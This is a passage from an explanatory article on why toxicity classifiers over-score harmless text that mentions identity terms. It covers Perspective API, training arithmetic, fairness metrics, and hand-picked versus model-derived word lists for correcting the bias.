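# Hand-picked identity word lists for reducing bias in text classifiers: what they miss, what they over-correct and what could replace them

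## How a text classifier learns to treat identity words as abuse

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how abusive or hateful a text is. News sites and social platforms use these scores to hide comments or to decide which ones a human moderator should read first. Many of these classifiers give high scores to harmless texts that contain an identity term, meaning a word or phrase that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". Engineers often try to fix this by picking a list of identity terms by hand and training the classifier to stop relying on them. Researchers disagree about how well this works, since the people who write the list may leave out words that matter and include words that do not.

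The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that launched a free comment-scoring service called Perspective API in 2017. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that Jigsaw's early classifiers gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". According to *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017), the technology site Engadget got a score of 87% for "I am a gay black woman" and a very low one for "I am a man". Jigsaw answered that the technology was at an early stage and would improve. Its engineers later published more examples in Vasserman's slides, *Conversation—AI*, where an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scores 0.82 out of 1 and a one-line definition of "Muslim" scores 0.46.

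Perspective still became a standard tool. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and identifies 241 research papers that use or study it. Perspective is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Newer moderation systems, built on large language models, still make this mistake. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, includes a sentence whose writer describes coming out to their parents as both hard and freeing. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged it as harmful, but Gemma-2-9B did not. In a broader test, reported in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran web sentences through Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta. It flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention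 transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. The rates were 30.1% for women and 19.4% for men. These rates cover only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, so they are little guide to ordinary text, and some of the sentences may have deserved to be flagged. Still, two annotators who read a sample of 500 would have kept 91.3% of what the moderation models flagged. Neither study shows why the newer models behave this way, but the cause is much better understood for the older classifiers.

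### How training turns a word into a shortcut

A toxicity classifier learns from a large number of comments that people have labeled toxic or harmless, not from hand-written rules. A training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) did this in *Ex Machina* with comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each labeled by at least ten crowd workers. In their simplest classifier, every short run of words or letters has a weight. The classifier adds up the weights of the runs that occur in a comment and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

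Training reduces a penalty known as cross-entropy. In its two-way form, a toxic comment with score *s* costs −log *s*, and a harmless one costs −log(1 − *s*), so a confident mistake costs far more than a hesitant one. Suppose now that a share *p* of the comments containing "gay" carry the toxic label, and that the classifier has nothing else to go on. The average cost of giving all of them the score *s* is

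−*p* log *s* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *s*),

and this is smallest when *s* equals *p*. The training program therefore pushes the score towards the share of toxic comments among those that contain the word. "I am a gay man" is close to the pure case, because its other words turn up everywhere and carry almost no information. In longer comments the insults around the word absorb part of the blame, so the weight on "gay" itself ends up smaller than *p* alone would imply.

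Dixon and colleagues used a more capable design, a convolutional neural network, which looks at several neighbouring words together. Such a network can in principle treat "gay" differently in an insult and in a self-description. They argue that it will not do so when the training data contain too few harmless uses of the word. Treating every "gay" as a sign of abuse then produces almost no errors for training to correct.

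This can happen even when the people who label the comments make no mistakes. Jigsaw audited its labels before release, but its classifier still produced false positives, harmless texts marked as toxic. *Pinpointing the Bias*, a Google lesson for developers, attributes them to a shortage of harmless comments that mention identity. *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page from Jigsaw's Conversation AI research programme, describes an extreme case in which every comment on sexuality in the data is a personal attack. A classifier trained on that data will probably score any discussion of sexuality as toxic.

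### How far the words differ

How strong the shortcut can be depends on the word. Dixon and colleagues counted how often identity terms occur in their Wikipedia comments. "Gay" appears in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of all comments. Those two figures are not yet the quantity that matters for training, which is the share of comments with "gay" that are toxic. Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(toxic | word) = P(word | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P(word).

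About 9.6% of the comments in the general test set are toxic. Out of 100,000 comments, 9,600 are toxic, and 3% of those, or 288, contain "gay". The word appears in 500 comments altogether, so about 58% of the comments containing it are toxic. The same calculation gives very different results for other terms.

| Identity term | Found in this share of toxic comments | Found in this share of all comments | Implied share of its comments that are toxic |
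|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A classifier learns almost nothing from the words "feminist" and "atheist", because comments containing them are toxic about as often as other comments. The odds that a comment is toxic are roughly thirteen times as high when it contains "gay". In these counts, "gay" is the only identity term for which more than half of the comments are toxic, though "queer" is close. The statement in Google's lesson that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic is therefore too broad.

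The figures in the last column are rough. The published percentages look rounded to one significant digit, and that alone could put the true share for "gay" anywhere from about 44% to 75%. The 9.6% also describes the test comments, not the training comments. Small counts make the rows for rare words even less certain. The training set held 127,820 comments, so "bisexual" occurred in about 38 of them, and one or two comments more or less would change its row noticeably. The ranking from "gay" down to "atheist" is reliable enough, but small gaps between neighbouring words are not meaningful.

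Part of the skew comes from how researchers collected the comments. Attacks are rare on Wikipedia, and Wulczyn and colleagues found them in only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments. That is too few to train on, so they added 78,126 comments written by users around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Adding these comments raises the toxic share for every word. In the counts above, "gay" occurs in 3% of toxic comments and, by subtraction, in about 0.23% of harmless ones. If those two rates held on ordinary discussion pages, where only 0.9% of comments are attacks, about one comment in ten containing "gay" would be toxic, rather than six in ten. The rates would surely not hold exactly, but a classifier trained on the enriched data clearly starts with an inflated estimate of how often comments containing the word are toxic.

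Toxic comments tend to be short, and Dixon and colleagues found that the toxic share among comments with a given identity term varies with length. A five-word sentence like "I am a gay man" therefore gets a higher toxicity score both because it is short and because it contains the word "gay".

Other sites show similar imbalances, but different words have the highest toxic rates. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released 1.8 million comments from online forums with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), and 8% of the comments are toxic. For a subset of 450,000, human raters also marked which groups each comment refers to. Of the comments that refer to homosexual people, 28% were toxic, compared with 23% for heterosexual people, 21% for transgender people and about 14% for women. In the Wikipedia counts, roughly 6% of comments containing the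 word "heterosexual" are toxic, which is, if anything, below average.

### What counts as unintended bias

Any classifier is biased in the sense that it favours some texts over others; a toxicity classifier is supposed to score toxic comments higher. Dixon and colleagues use the term "unintended bias" for differences that nobody wanted. They start from a general definition, in which a model is biased if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. For text, this becomes performing better on comments *about* some groups. Since a program cannot easily tell what a comment is about, they narrow the definition again to say that a model has unintended bias if it performs better on comments containing some identity terms than on comments containing others. This definition concerns the groups a text mentions, whoever wrote it.

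They distinguish this from unfairness, which depends on how people use the scores. If a site deletes everything above a threshold, a classifier that over-scores "gay" makes it harder to talk about being gay. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and the site publishes comments once they are cleared, the same classifier gets harmless comments containing "gay" online sooner than other comments.

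To apply the definition, someone must choose which identity terms to compare. Dixon and colleagues wrote a list of 51 by hand, including "queer", "Muslim", "deaf", "Canadian" and "middle aged". Such a list can define the bias, by fixing the words on which a classifier should perform equally well. It can guide the correction, as when Dixon and colleagues used their counts to decide which terms needed extra harmless training examples. It can also supply the words for testing the result. Their study used one list for all three purposes, but an engineer could correct a classifier with one list and test it with another, or correct it without a list and still need one for testing. When one list serves all three purposes, a word missing from it gets no correction, and the test won't show that it needed one.

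### The template test set and the measures

Real comments are poorly suited to measuring this sort of bias, because comments with "gay" differ from comments with "Canadian" in many other ways. Dixon and colleagues therefore built a test set of artificial sentences from templates in which only the identity term changes. Harmless templates include "I am a ⟨identity⟩ person, ask me anything" and toxic ones include "I hate all ⟨identity⟩". Filling every template with every term gave about 77,000 sentences, or some 1,500 per term, half of them toxic. If a classifier passes a sentence with "Canadian" and flags the same sentence with "gay", the difference is due to the identity term.

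Their main summary of the results is the false positive equality difference. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier marks as toxic at a chosen threshold. They compute it once for the whole test set and once for each term *t*, and add up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|.

If a list has three words, with 100 harmless sentences for each, a classifier might wrongly flag 50 sentences with "gay", 20 with "Muslim" and 5 with "feminist". The overall rate is then 75 out of 300, or 0.25. The three words' rates differ from it by 0.25, 0.05 and 0.20, which add up to 0.50. If a correction brings "gay" down to 20 wrong flags, the overall rate falls to 0.15 and the sum to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.20. The sum is zero whenever the words' rates are equal, even if they are high, as when a classifier wrongly flags 40 sentences for each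 word. The sum also tends to grow with the number of words, so totals from lists of different lengths are not comparable. The false negative equality difference is calculated the same way from the toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

Both sums depend on the threshold, and many sites use the raw scores. Measures based on AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, don't require a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn toxic text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one; 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Dixon and colleagues first proposed a version called pinned AUC, computed on a sample of texts with one identity term mixed with an equally large sample of all texts. It proved unreliable when groups differ in the share of their texts that are toxic, and Borkan and colleagues replaced it with a set of measures that includes three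 AUCs. Each is computed on a different pairing of toxic and harmless texts, drawn from the subgroup (texts that mention one identity) and the background (all the rest).

| Measure | Toxic texts from | Harmless texts from | A low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | the classifier cannot tell abuse from harmless talk within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | harmless texts about the group score too high; false positives are likely |
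| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | toxic texts about the group score too low; the classifier is likely to miss abuse |

A single AUC measure can miss bias, as an example with eight texts shows. Suppose two harmless background texts, which don't contain the word "gay", score 0.1 and 0.2, and two toxic ones score 0.6 and 0.7. Two harmless texts containing "gay" score 0.5 and 0.65, and two toxic ones score 0.9 and 0.95. Subgroup AUC and BNSP AUC are both 1. But BPSN AUC, which compares toxic background texts with harmless "gay" texts, is only 0.75, because the harmless text at 0.65 outranks the toxic one at 0.6 and only three of the four pairs are in the right order. No threshold can flag both toxic background texts without also flagging a harmless "gay" text.

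Perspective's first public model showed much the same pattern. On the template sentences, Borkan and colleagues found high subgroup and BNSP AUCs for every term, but BPSN AUC was low for "homosexual", "gay" and "lesbian" and somewhat low for "transgender" and "heterosexual". The classifier could tell abusive from harmless sentences within each group, but it gave higher scores overall to sentences that mentioned some groups. The Wikipedia counts would predict most of the affected words, but not "heterosexual", since comments containing it were rarely toxic there. Its raised score may come from related words such as "homosexual", or from training data other than the comments that Dixon and colleagues counted. A word's frequency in toxic comments therefore does not fully predict how a trained classifier will score it.

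## The case for a hand-picked word list

Engineers who want a classifier to stop over-scoring words such as "gay" have to tell the training program which words to treat differently, and the most direct way is to list them. Researchers have built lists of 25 to about 15,000 terms. They disagree about where the words should come from, but they give much the same reasons for using a list.

### Why write the words down

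Many fairness methods compare a model's errors across groups of people, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. Websites rarely know this about their commenters. Dixon and colleagues worked with identity terms partly for that reason, because the words in a comment are visible whoever wrote it. *TIDE* (Klu and Sethi, 2023), a paper from Google Research, explains that data on group membership are hard to get because privacy laws restrict them, human annotation is expensive, and datasets sort people into groups inconsistently.

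A list also takes little work to write, and anyone can check it. Dixon and colleagues' charts of error rates include "Sikh" and "Taoist" but not "Hindu", and a reader can spot that gap without knowing any machine learning. Smith, Hall and colleagues, who built a much longer list at Meta, argue in *I'm sorry to hear that* (2022) that when a model goes wrong on one listed term, its developers can trace the fault to that term. They can also check whether the term is rarer than the others, or a different part of speech, before they call the result bias.

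Smith and colleagues also defend lists on moral grounds. They accept that methods for measuring bias without a list have some appeal, because anyone who selects terms is sorting people into categories. But they argue that without a list, developers cannot be sure they have included everyone, and nobody is accountable for how the method divides people up. Ignoring a group amounts to deciding that bias against it is not worth measuring.

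A hand-picked list matters most for groups that seldom appear in the data. The Wikipedia comments contain "bisexual" too rarely for a count of toxic comments to show much, but a person can still put the word on the list. The law also starts from named groups. The EU's AI Act requires developers to look for bias against groups protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which names sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, among others. Somebody has to turn those categories into words before a program can search for them.

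### Adding harmless examples of the listed words

Dixon and colleagues used their list of 51 terms to decide where the training data needed more harmless text. They counted the toxic comments for each term separately by length, because their network was sensitive to length. For the terms with the most lopsided counts, they added harmless texts until the toxic share in each length range matched the share in the whole dataset.

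The number of texts to add follows from simple arithmetic. If *t* toxic and *h* harmless comments of a given length contain the term, and a share *q* of all comments of that length is toxic, the engineer needs

*n* = *t* ÷ *q* − *t* − *h*

extra harmless texts. Suppose 30 toxic and 20 harmless short comments contain "gay", and 10% of all short comments are toxic. Then *n* is 300 − 30 − 20, or 250. After the addition, 30 of 300 short comments with "gay" are toxic, and the word no longer predicts the label.

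Paying people to find and label more harmless comments about these groups could have been too expensive. Dixon and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia articles instead, which they assumed were harmless. To check, they had people label 1,000 of the passages, and 99.5% were harmless. They added 4,620 passages to 127,820 comments, an increase of less than 4%.

Any extra training text might improve a classifier, so the researchers also trained a control on the original comments plus 4,620 passages picked at random from Wikipedia articles. They trained each of the three versions ten times because results vary from run to run. A lower equality difference means less bias, and a higher AUC means better ranking.

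| Measure | Original data | Passages chosen by identity term | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The differences in false positive rates shrank by 29%, and the classifier ranked ordinary comments almost as well as before. The random passages did not help. The false negative differences also fell slightly, although the new passages were all harmless and gave the classifier no new examples of abuse.

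Each of the 51 terms contributes a gap of at most 1 to the equality difference. A single classifier therefore cannot reach 74, so the published sums probably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 14.5 percentage points on average before the correction and about 10.4 afterwards. The correction reduced the bias but left most of it in place.

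The control shows that the choice of passages mattered, but not quite that the choice of words did. Unlike the random passages, the chosen ones also matched the lengths at which harmless text was scarce. A control using passages of the same lengths without identity terms would have separated the two effects.

Dixon and colleagues, who produced the first well-known list-based correction, hoped that later work would remove the need for people to pick the terms, either by having a program find the words affected by bias or by developing corrections that need no list. They also wanted to depend less on single words, since "white" and "black" often appear in contexts unrelated to people.

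### Penalising reliance on the listed words

Extra training data influence a classifier only indirectly. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, changed the training objective itself. They penalised the classifier whenever a listed word, taken on its own, pushed a text towards the "hate" label. This technique, called explanation regularisation, relies on a feature attribution, a number that measures how far one word pushed the classifier towards its decision.

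The simplest attribution method is occlusion, which blanks out a word and measures how much the classifier's score changes. The result depends on the neighbouring words. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a sentiment classifier. Blanking out "interesting" in "not interesting" makes the phrase less negative, so occlusion gives "interesting" a negative attribution, even though the negativity comes from "not".

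Their remedy, Sampling and Occlusion, estimates what a word does across many contexts:

1. Take the word and a window of a few words around it.
2. Have a small language model, trained on the same data, fill the window with other plausible words, several times over.
3. Score each new version twice, once with the word in place and once with a meaningless filler in its place.
4. Average the differences between the two scores.

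To judge "very" in "The film is very interesting", the method might therefore score sentences like "The film was very dull" as well, each with and without "very". In symbols, the attribution of a word *w* is

φ(*w*) = average over sampled contexts of [*s*(text with *w*) − *s*(text with *w* blanked out)].

In the hate speech version, *s* is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". Suppose three sampled versions of a sentence with "Muslim" score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, and the same versions with the word blanked out score −0.3, −0.4 and −0.3. The differences are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so the attribution of "Muslim" is their average, 1.0.

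Jin and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after training it further to judge the sentiment of short texts. The method's attributions for single words had a correlation of 0.63 with the weights of a simple word-counting model, compared with 0.22 for plain occlusion. For whole phrases, they used a better standard, people's ratings, and the correlations were 0.66 for the method and 0.41 for plain occlusion.

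Kennedy and colleagues built this attribution into the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*L* = *L*′ + α Σ φ(*w*)².

*L*′ is the ordinary classification loss. The sum runs over the words in the text that are on the list, and α sets the strength of the penalty. An attribution of 1.0 adds a penalty of 0.1 at the weak setting (α = 0.1) and 1.0 at the strong one (α = 1). The cross-entropy loss for scoring a harmless text at 0.5 is about 0.69, so only the strong penalty exceeds the loss from such an uncertain prediction. Because the penalty squares the attribution, halving a word's attribution cuts its penalty by three quarters, and training concentrates on the words with the largest attributions.

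The penalty applies only to a word's average contribution, independent of the words around it. A classifier can still learn that "Muslims" next to a word for vermin is hateful, as long as "Muslims" alone counts for little. Kennedy and colleagues suggest this as a likely reason why the penalty reduced hate detection less than deleting the listed words outright, which they also tried.

#### A list that a model proposed and people pruned

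"Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation" takes its word list from a simple word-counting classifier trained on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The list has 25 words that identify a group in a broad sense, picked from those to which the classifier gave the most weight. It includes "Muslim", "Jews", "blacks", "gay" and "transgender", but also "Allah", "race" and "religion", which do not name groups of people, and what seems to be a misspelling of "Democrat". It has no words for disability or age.

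The list was only partly manual, because a simple model proposed the candidates and people decided which of them were identity terms. This gave the researchers reason to believe that each word caused trouble in their data, which they would not have had for a list written without consulting the data. The drawback is that a word the model did not rely on could not get onto the list.

Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, give some idea of how much the human review in this procedure helps. They took an earlier method in which researchers reviewed the top 200 candidate words by hand and replaced the review with a numerical cut-off. The program then hid every word that occurred unusually often with an identity label from the classifier, 751 words in all. With the label "Muslim" it caught "mosque" and "Quran",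 but also "world" and "Europe". The classifier's F1 for toxic comments fell from 0.64 to 0.55. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic texts that the classifier catches. Anyone reading the list would have removed "world", but Schäfer and colleagues did not test a pruned list, so some of the loss may come from hiding words at all.

#### What the penalty achieved

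Kennedy and colleagues trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and tested it on 1,586 others. To count false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles with a balanced mix of the 25 terms and assumed that none was hate speech. Accuracy on these articles is the share that the classifier labels as not hateful. The table gives means over ten training runs, in per cent, with standard deviations.

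| Version of BERT | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | Accuracy on news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.87 ± 1.7 | 66.83 ± 7.0 | 67.91 ± 3.1 | 77.79 ± 4.8 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 70.17 ± 2.5 | 69.03 ± 3.0 | 69.52 ± 1.3 | 83.16 ± 5.0 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 64.29 ± 3.1 | 69.41 ± 3.8 | 66.67 ± 2.5 | 90.06 ± 2.6 |

Plain BERT wrongly flagged about 2,780 of the 12,500 news articles. The weak penalty reduced this to about 2,100 and the strong one to about 1,240. A mean over ten runs is uncertain by roughly a third of the standard deviation, so the reduction from the strong penalty is far too large to be chance, and the reduction from the weak one is probably real. The changes in F1, up 1.6 points and down 1.2, are small enough to be chance. The penalty therefore appears to have removed many false positives with little or no loss in F1.

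The average precision scores, however, imply that plain BERT flagged about 107 harmless Gab posts and BERT with the strong penalty about 143. The penalty that halved false positives in the news therefore raised them by a third on the site that supplied the training data. One possible reason is that the classifier now relied more on general hostility, which is common on Gab. The attributions fit that explanation. After training with the penalty, "Muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of words by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards "hate", while "bastard", "punished" and "infection" rose. But "stayed" and "alive" rose too, which suggests that some of the changes were noise. Some words that were not on the list, such as "mosques" and "Muhammad", also fell.

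On sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, Kennedy and colleagues used only the ten terms from their list that also ranked high in a simple classifier trained on that data. Plain BERT needed much less correction here, since it already avoided flagging 92.29% of the news articles containing those terms as hate speech. The strong penalty raised this to 95.40% with no clear change in F1.

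Sampling the neighbouring words improved results on Gab. A penalty based on plain occlusion reached 89.43% accuracy on news articles, nearly the same as the strong penalty, but its F1 on Gab was only 64.14. The full method took about four times as long to train as plain BERT, or about 20 minutes per pass through the Gab data on a single graphics card, which a university group could manage in 2020.

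Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments with the published code. On Gab, the weak penalty raised F1 from 60.14 to 64.24 and accuracy on news articles from 70.48 to 74.56. Both gains match the direction of the original results, but the scores are lower and vary widely. They reran the strong penalty only on Stormfront, where accuracy on news articles fell from 91.87 to 90.86 instead of rising. The rerun supports a modest benefit on data with a large bias and none where the bias was already small.

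### Longer lists from better sources

Critics can object that a list of 25 or 51 words is too short and omits whatever its writers did not think of. One reply is to keep the list and build it properly, which two large companies tried to do.

To build their word list, HolisticBias, Smith and colleagues at Meta first brainstormed terms on 13 themes, including ability, age, body type, religion and social class. They then used software to suggest each term's 50 nearest neighbours, meaning the words that occur in the most similar contexts, along with synonyms and antonyms from a dictionary database. Next they asked more than two dozen people for corrections and additions, including specialists in racial justice or in the language that disabled people prefer, and members of the groups in question. The final list had 594 terms, which they combined with nouns such as "grandma" and 26 sentence patterns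 to make 459,758 test sentences.

The point of consulting so many people was to collect the words that groups use for themselves. Meta AI's *Introducing two new datasets to help measure fairness and mitigate AI bias* (2022) contrasts these words with dictionary terms and adds that older tests used broad labels like "Asian", which would miss a bias against Japanese people in particular. The list that Smith and colleagues printed has more specific terms, such as "Filipina" and "Vietnamese-American", but its nationalities cover only countries from which many people have moved to the United States, and "Japanese" is not among them. "Japanese" does appear among the 51 terms of Dixon and colleagues.

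HolisticBias also marks terms that members of a group dislike, such as "wheelchair-bound", but keeps them on the list because people still write them and classifiers will have to process them. It omits outright slurs, which ordinary blocklists can catch. Smith and colleagues describe it as a living list and invite additions, partly because a fixed list would present one way of classifying people as permanent. By the time of *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023), it had more than 600 terms.

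A hand-picked list is mostly useful for finding bias in classifiers. Smith and colleagues ran the sentences through a classifier that detects offensive remarks in chat, and it often rated sentences like "I'm …" as offensive when the blank held "gay" or "with a limb difference". A list without disability phrases would have missed the bias against "with a limb difference". But they did not correct that classifier. The reductions they report, 13% for one chatbot and 24% for another, are in how much a chatbot's tone varies with the identity that a user mentions. One of their chatbots, for instance, told a user who was hard of hearing that it was sorry to hear that. After the correction, the second chatbot's replies became slightly more offensive, as measured by the same classifier.

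Klu and Sethi built a larger and more detailed lexicon called TIDAL. They took their first terms from United Nations population tables, a catalogue of religions and ethnic groups that political scientists use, the glossaries of two American LGBTQ organisations and Wikipedia's names for nationalities. Linguists and software then added plurals, common misspellings and combinations like "trans folks". Paid contributors looked up each term and recorded which group it names, whether it can be an insult, and whether it also has a meaning unrelated to identity, as "black" does. The lexicon has about 15,000 forms of roughly 1,400 basic terms, though the paper's counts differ slightly.

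Klu and Sethi built a tool that finds identity terms in comments and compared several versions of it. Simple matching against the lexicon scored an F1 of about 91%. Adding filters meant to tell whether a word referred to a person or a colour made the tool miss more genuine mentions and lowered its overall score. The lexicon was more useful to human raters. When the tool highlighted likely identity terms, raters' agreement on which words referred to identity rose from 0.40 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on whether a comment was toxic rose by 14% when raters also saw the group and the connotation. Klu and Sethi warn that such hints could bias the labels.

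Two experiments tested the TIDAL lexicon as a way to correct classifiers. The first repeated the balancing procedure of Dixon and colleagues, but chose the extra Wikipedia passages with TIDAL instead of a short keyword list. The share of toxic comments and the classifier's performance both became more even across groups, but overall performance dropped. Adding copies of comments with the identity terms replaced by very different ones gave the best overall results and the most even ones.

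The second experiment used a training method that discourages the classifier from changing its score when an identity term is removed from a text. Klu and Sethi measured how often removing a term still flipped the verdict and compared this with the uncorrected classifier. Overall, flips were 0.37 percentage points more common after training with the keyword list and 0.08 points more common with TIDAL. For comments about homosexuality, flips were less common, by 0.30 points with the keyword list and 0.74 points with TIDAL. TIDAL, the larger lexicon, was consistently better than the keyword list, but the differences are tiny.

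Nor does a longer list necessarily cover more kinds of people.

| List | Size | Who proposed the words | Disability | Age | Body type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 51 | the researchers | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy and colleagues | 25 | a simple classifier, then the researchers | no | no | no |
| Smith and colleagues (HolisticBias) | 594 | the researchers, software and community members | yes | yes | yes |
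| Klu and Sethi (TIDAL) | about 15,000 | reference works, then linguists and paid contributors | no | no | no |

Klu and Sethi limited TIDAL to three areas: race and nationality, religion, and sexuality and gender. About 91% of its entries are in the first. Replacing Dixon and colleagues' 51 words with TIDAL would add thousands of ethnic names but remove "deaf", "blind" and "elderly". Consultation did more to broaden HolisticBias than size did to broaden TIDAL, which supports the view that it matters who writes the list. No experiment has yet compared all these lists on the same classifier, so there is little evidence that better sourcing produces better corrections.

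### Lists in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build word lists. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, cite the AI Act as a reason to clean training data and describe a procedure in which a language model helps to write a list of words for each group. The procedure uses the lists to measure how often each group appears, filters out stereotypes and then adds copies of sentences with the group words swapped.

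Görge and colleagues keep the list, though they find many faults with existing ones. Many are short, and some contain words that are merely associated with a group, such as "nurse" for women. One list for gender includes "cow" and "bull". Lists for religion often cover only Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Their own experiments cover gender, religion and age, with two genders and five religions. The cleaned data were measurably better, but language models they trained further on the data did not consistently do better on tests of bias. These were general-purpose models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the result is only indirect evidence about toxicity classifiers.

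Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on hate speech detection in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They took a fixed vocabulary for race, gender and religion from earlier studies and tried six corrections on BERT, including balancing in the style of Dixon and colleagues. None reduced bias consistently. Balancing narrowed the gap in false positive rates between religious groups from 5.77 to 3.09 points, but widened the gap between black and white from 0.50 to 2.42 and between women and men from 0.03 to 0.99. The race and gender gaps were so small to begin with that there was almost nothing to fix, and the correction may have added noise. In the replication on Stormfront, a correction aimed at a small bias also failed to help.

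Wang and colleagues, who tested newer models alongside BERT, are more positive about the idea behind explanation regularisation, the 2020 approach. They conclude that attributions on a fixed list of sensitive words can reveal which individual predictions are biased, and that penalising those attributions in training helps to reduce bias. However, the attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several finished models.

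Engineers may not need a word list to correct bias in large language models that classify text by following a written instruction. When Wang and colleagues added an instruction to be fair to the prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the gap in false positive rates between religious groups fell from 21.07 to 4.67 points, and the gaps for race and gender also narrowed. They still needed their word list to measure these gaps, because without it they could not have known which comments to compare.

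Hand-picked lists are now most often used to test models for bias. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes HolisticBias as a foundational resource for evaluating fairness. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies the template method to four current language models as hate speech classifiers, changing only the group that a hateful sentence attacks. By the usual measure, average accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences, all four score at least 95%. But each model sometimes caught the hatred when it was aimed at one group and missed it when the same words were aimed at another. This happened in 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. The audit covers seven groups and would not detect this problem for any others.

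## The case for letting the trained model reveal its biased words

People write a word list before training, based on what they expect a classifier to get wrong. They could instead train the classifier first and then look for the words it misuses. Kennedy and colleagues partly did this, picking their 25 words by hand from candidates produced by a simple word-counting classifier. *Power of Explanations* (Cai, Wunder and colleagues, 2022) argues for leaving people out of the search entirely, because the biases a classifier learns change with the dataset, the training settings and even the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. If two copies of a classifier trained on the same data can misuse different words, no list written in advance will fit both.

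The evidence for the three parts of this argument is uneven. The dataset clearly matters, since comments about heterosexual people were often toxic on the forums but not on Wikipedia. The type of model can matter too. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied on nine of ten suspicious patterns in the data, and RoBERTa relied on six. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that language models used as hate speech classifiers also differ widely in how often swapping the identity in a sentence changes their verdict.

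The evidence is weakest for an effect of the random seed. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on seeds, but they print only one list of biased words and do not show how it varied across their training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained both models with three seeds and got the same verdict on every pattern each time. However, they kept the ten patterns fixed, so a new search with each seed might have found different ones.

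### Two simple detectors

Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019), in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, built two early detectors for any word to which a classifier reacts unreasonably strongly, whether or not it names a social group. One of their classifiers gave "kat is a woman" a hate score of 0.63 and "alice is a woman" 0.23, so "kat" is a biased word for that classifier.

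One detector needs only the training data. It keeps each word that occurs more than a minimum number of times and appears in more hateful texts than neutral ones. It then ranks these words by the number of texts that contain them, and uses the ratio of hateful to neutral texts only to break ties. A word found in 500 texts, 260 of them hateful, therefore ranks above a word found in 100 texts, 95 of them hateful.

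The other detector needs only the classifier. It submits each word as a one-word text and marks the word as biased if the hate score reaches a threshold, usually near 0.5. If "muslims" alone scores 0.81, it goes on the list. Outsiders can run this test on a commercial service without seeing its training data. Badjatiya and colleagues ran it on Perspective in 2018, scoring 400,000 words and then writing sentences around words that scored high. "That arab killed the plants" scored 0.87, "those guys are nerds" 0.83 and "can you throw that garbage please" 0.74.

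They ran both detectors on about 96,000 Wikipedia comments and 20,000 tweets, and published the top-ranked words.

| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
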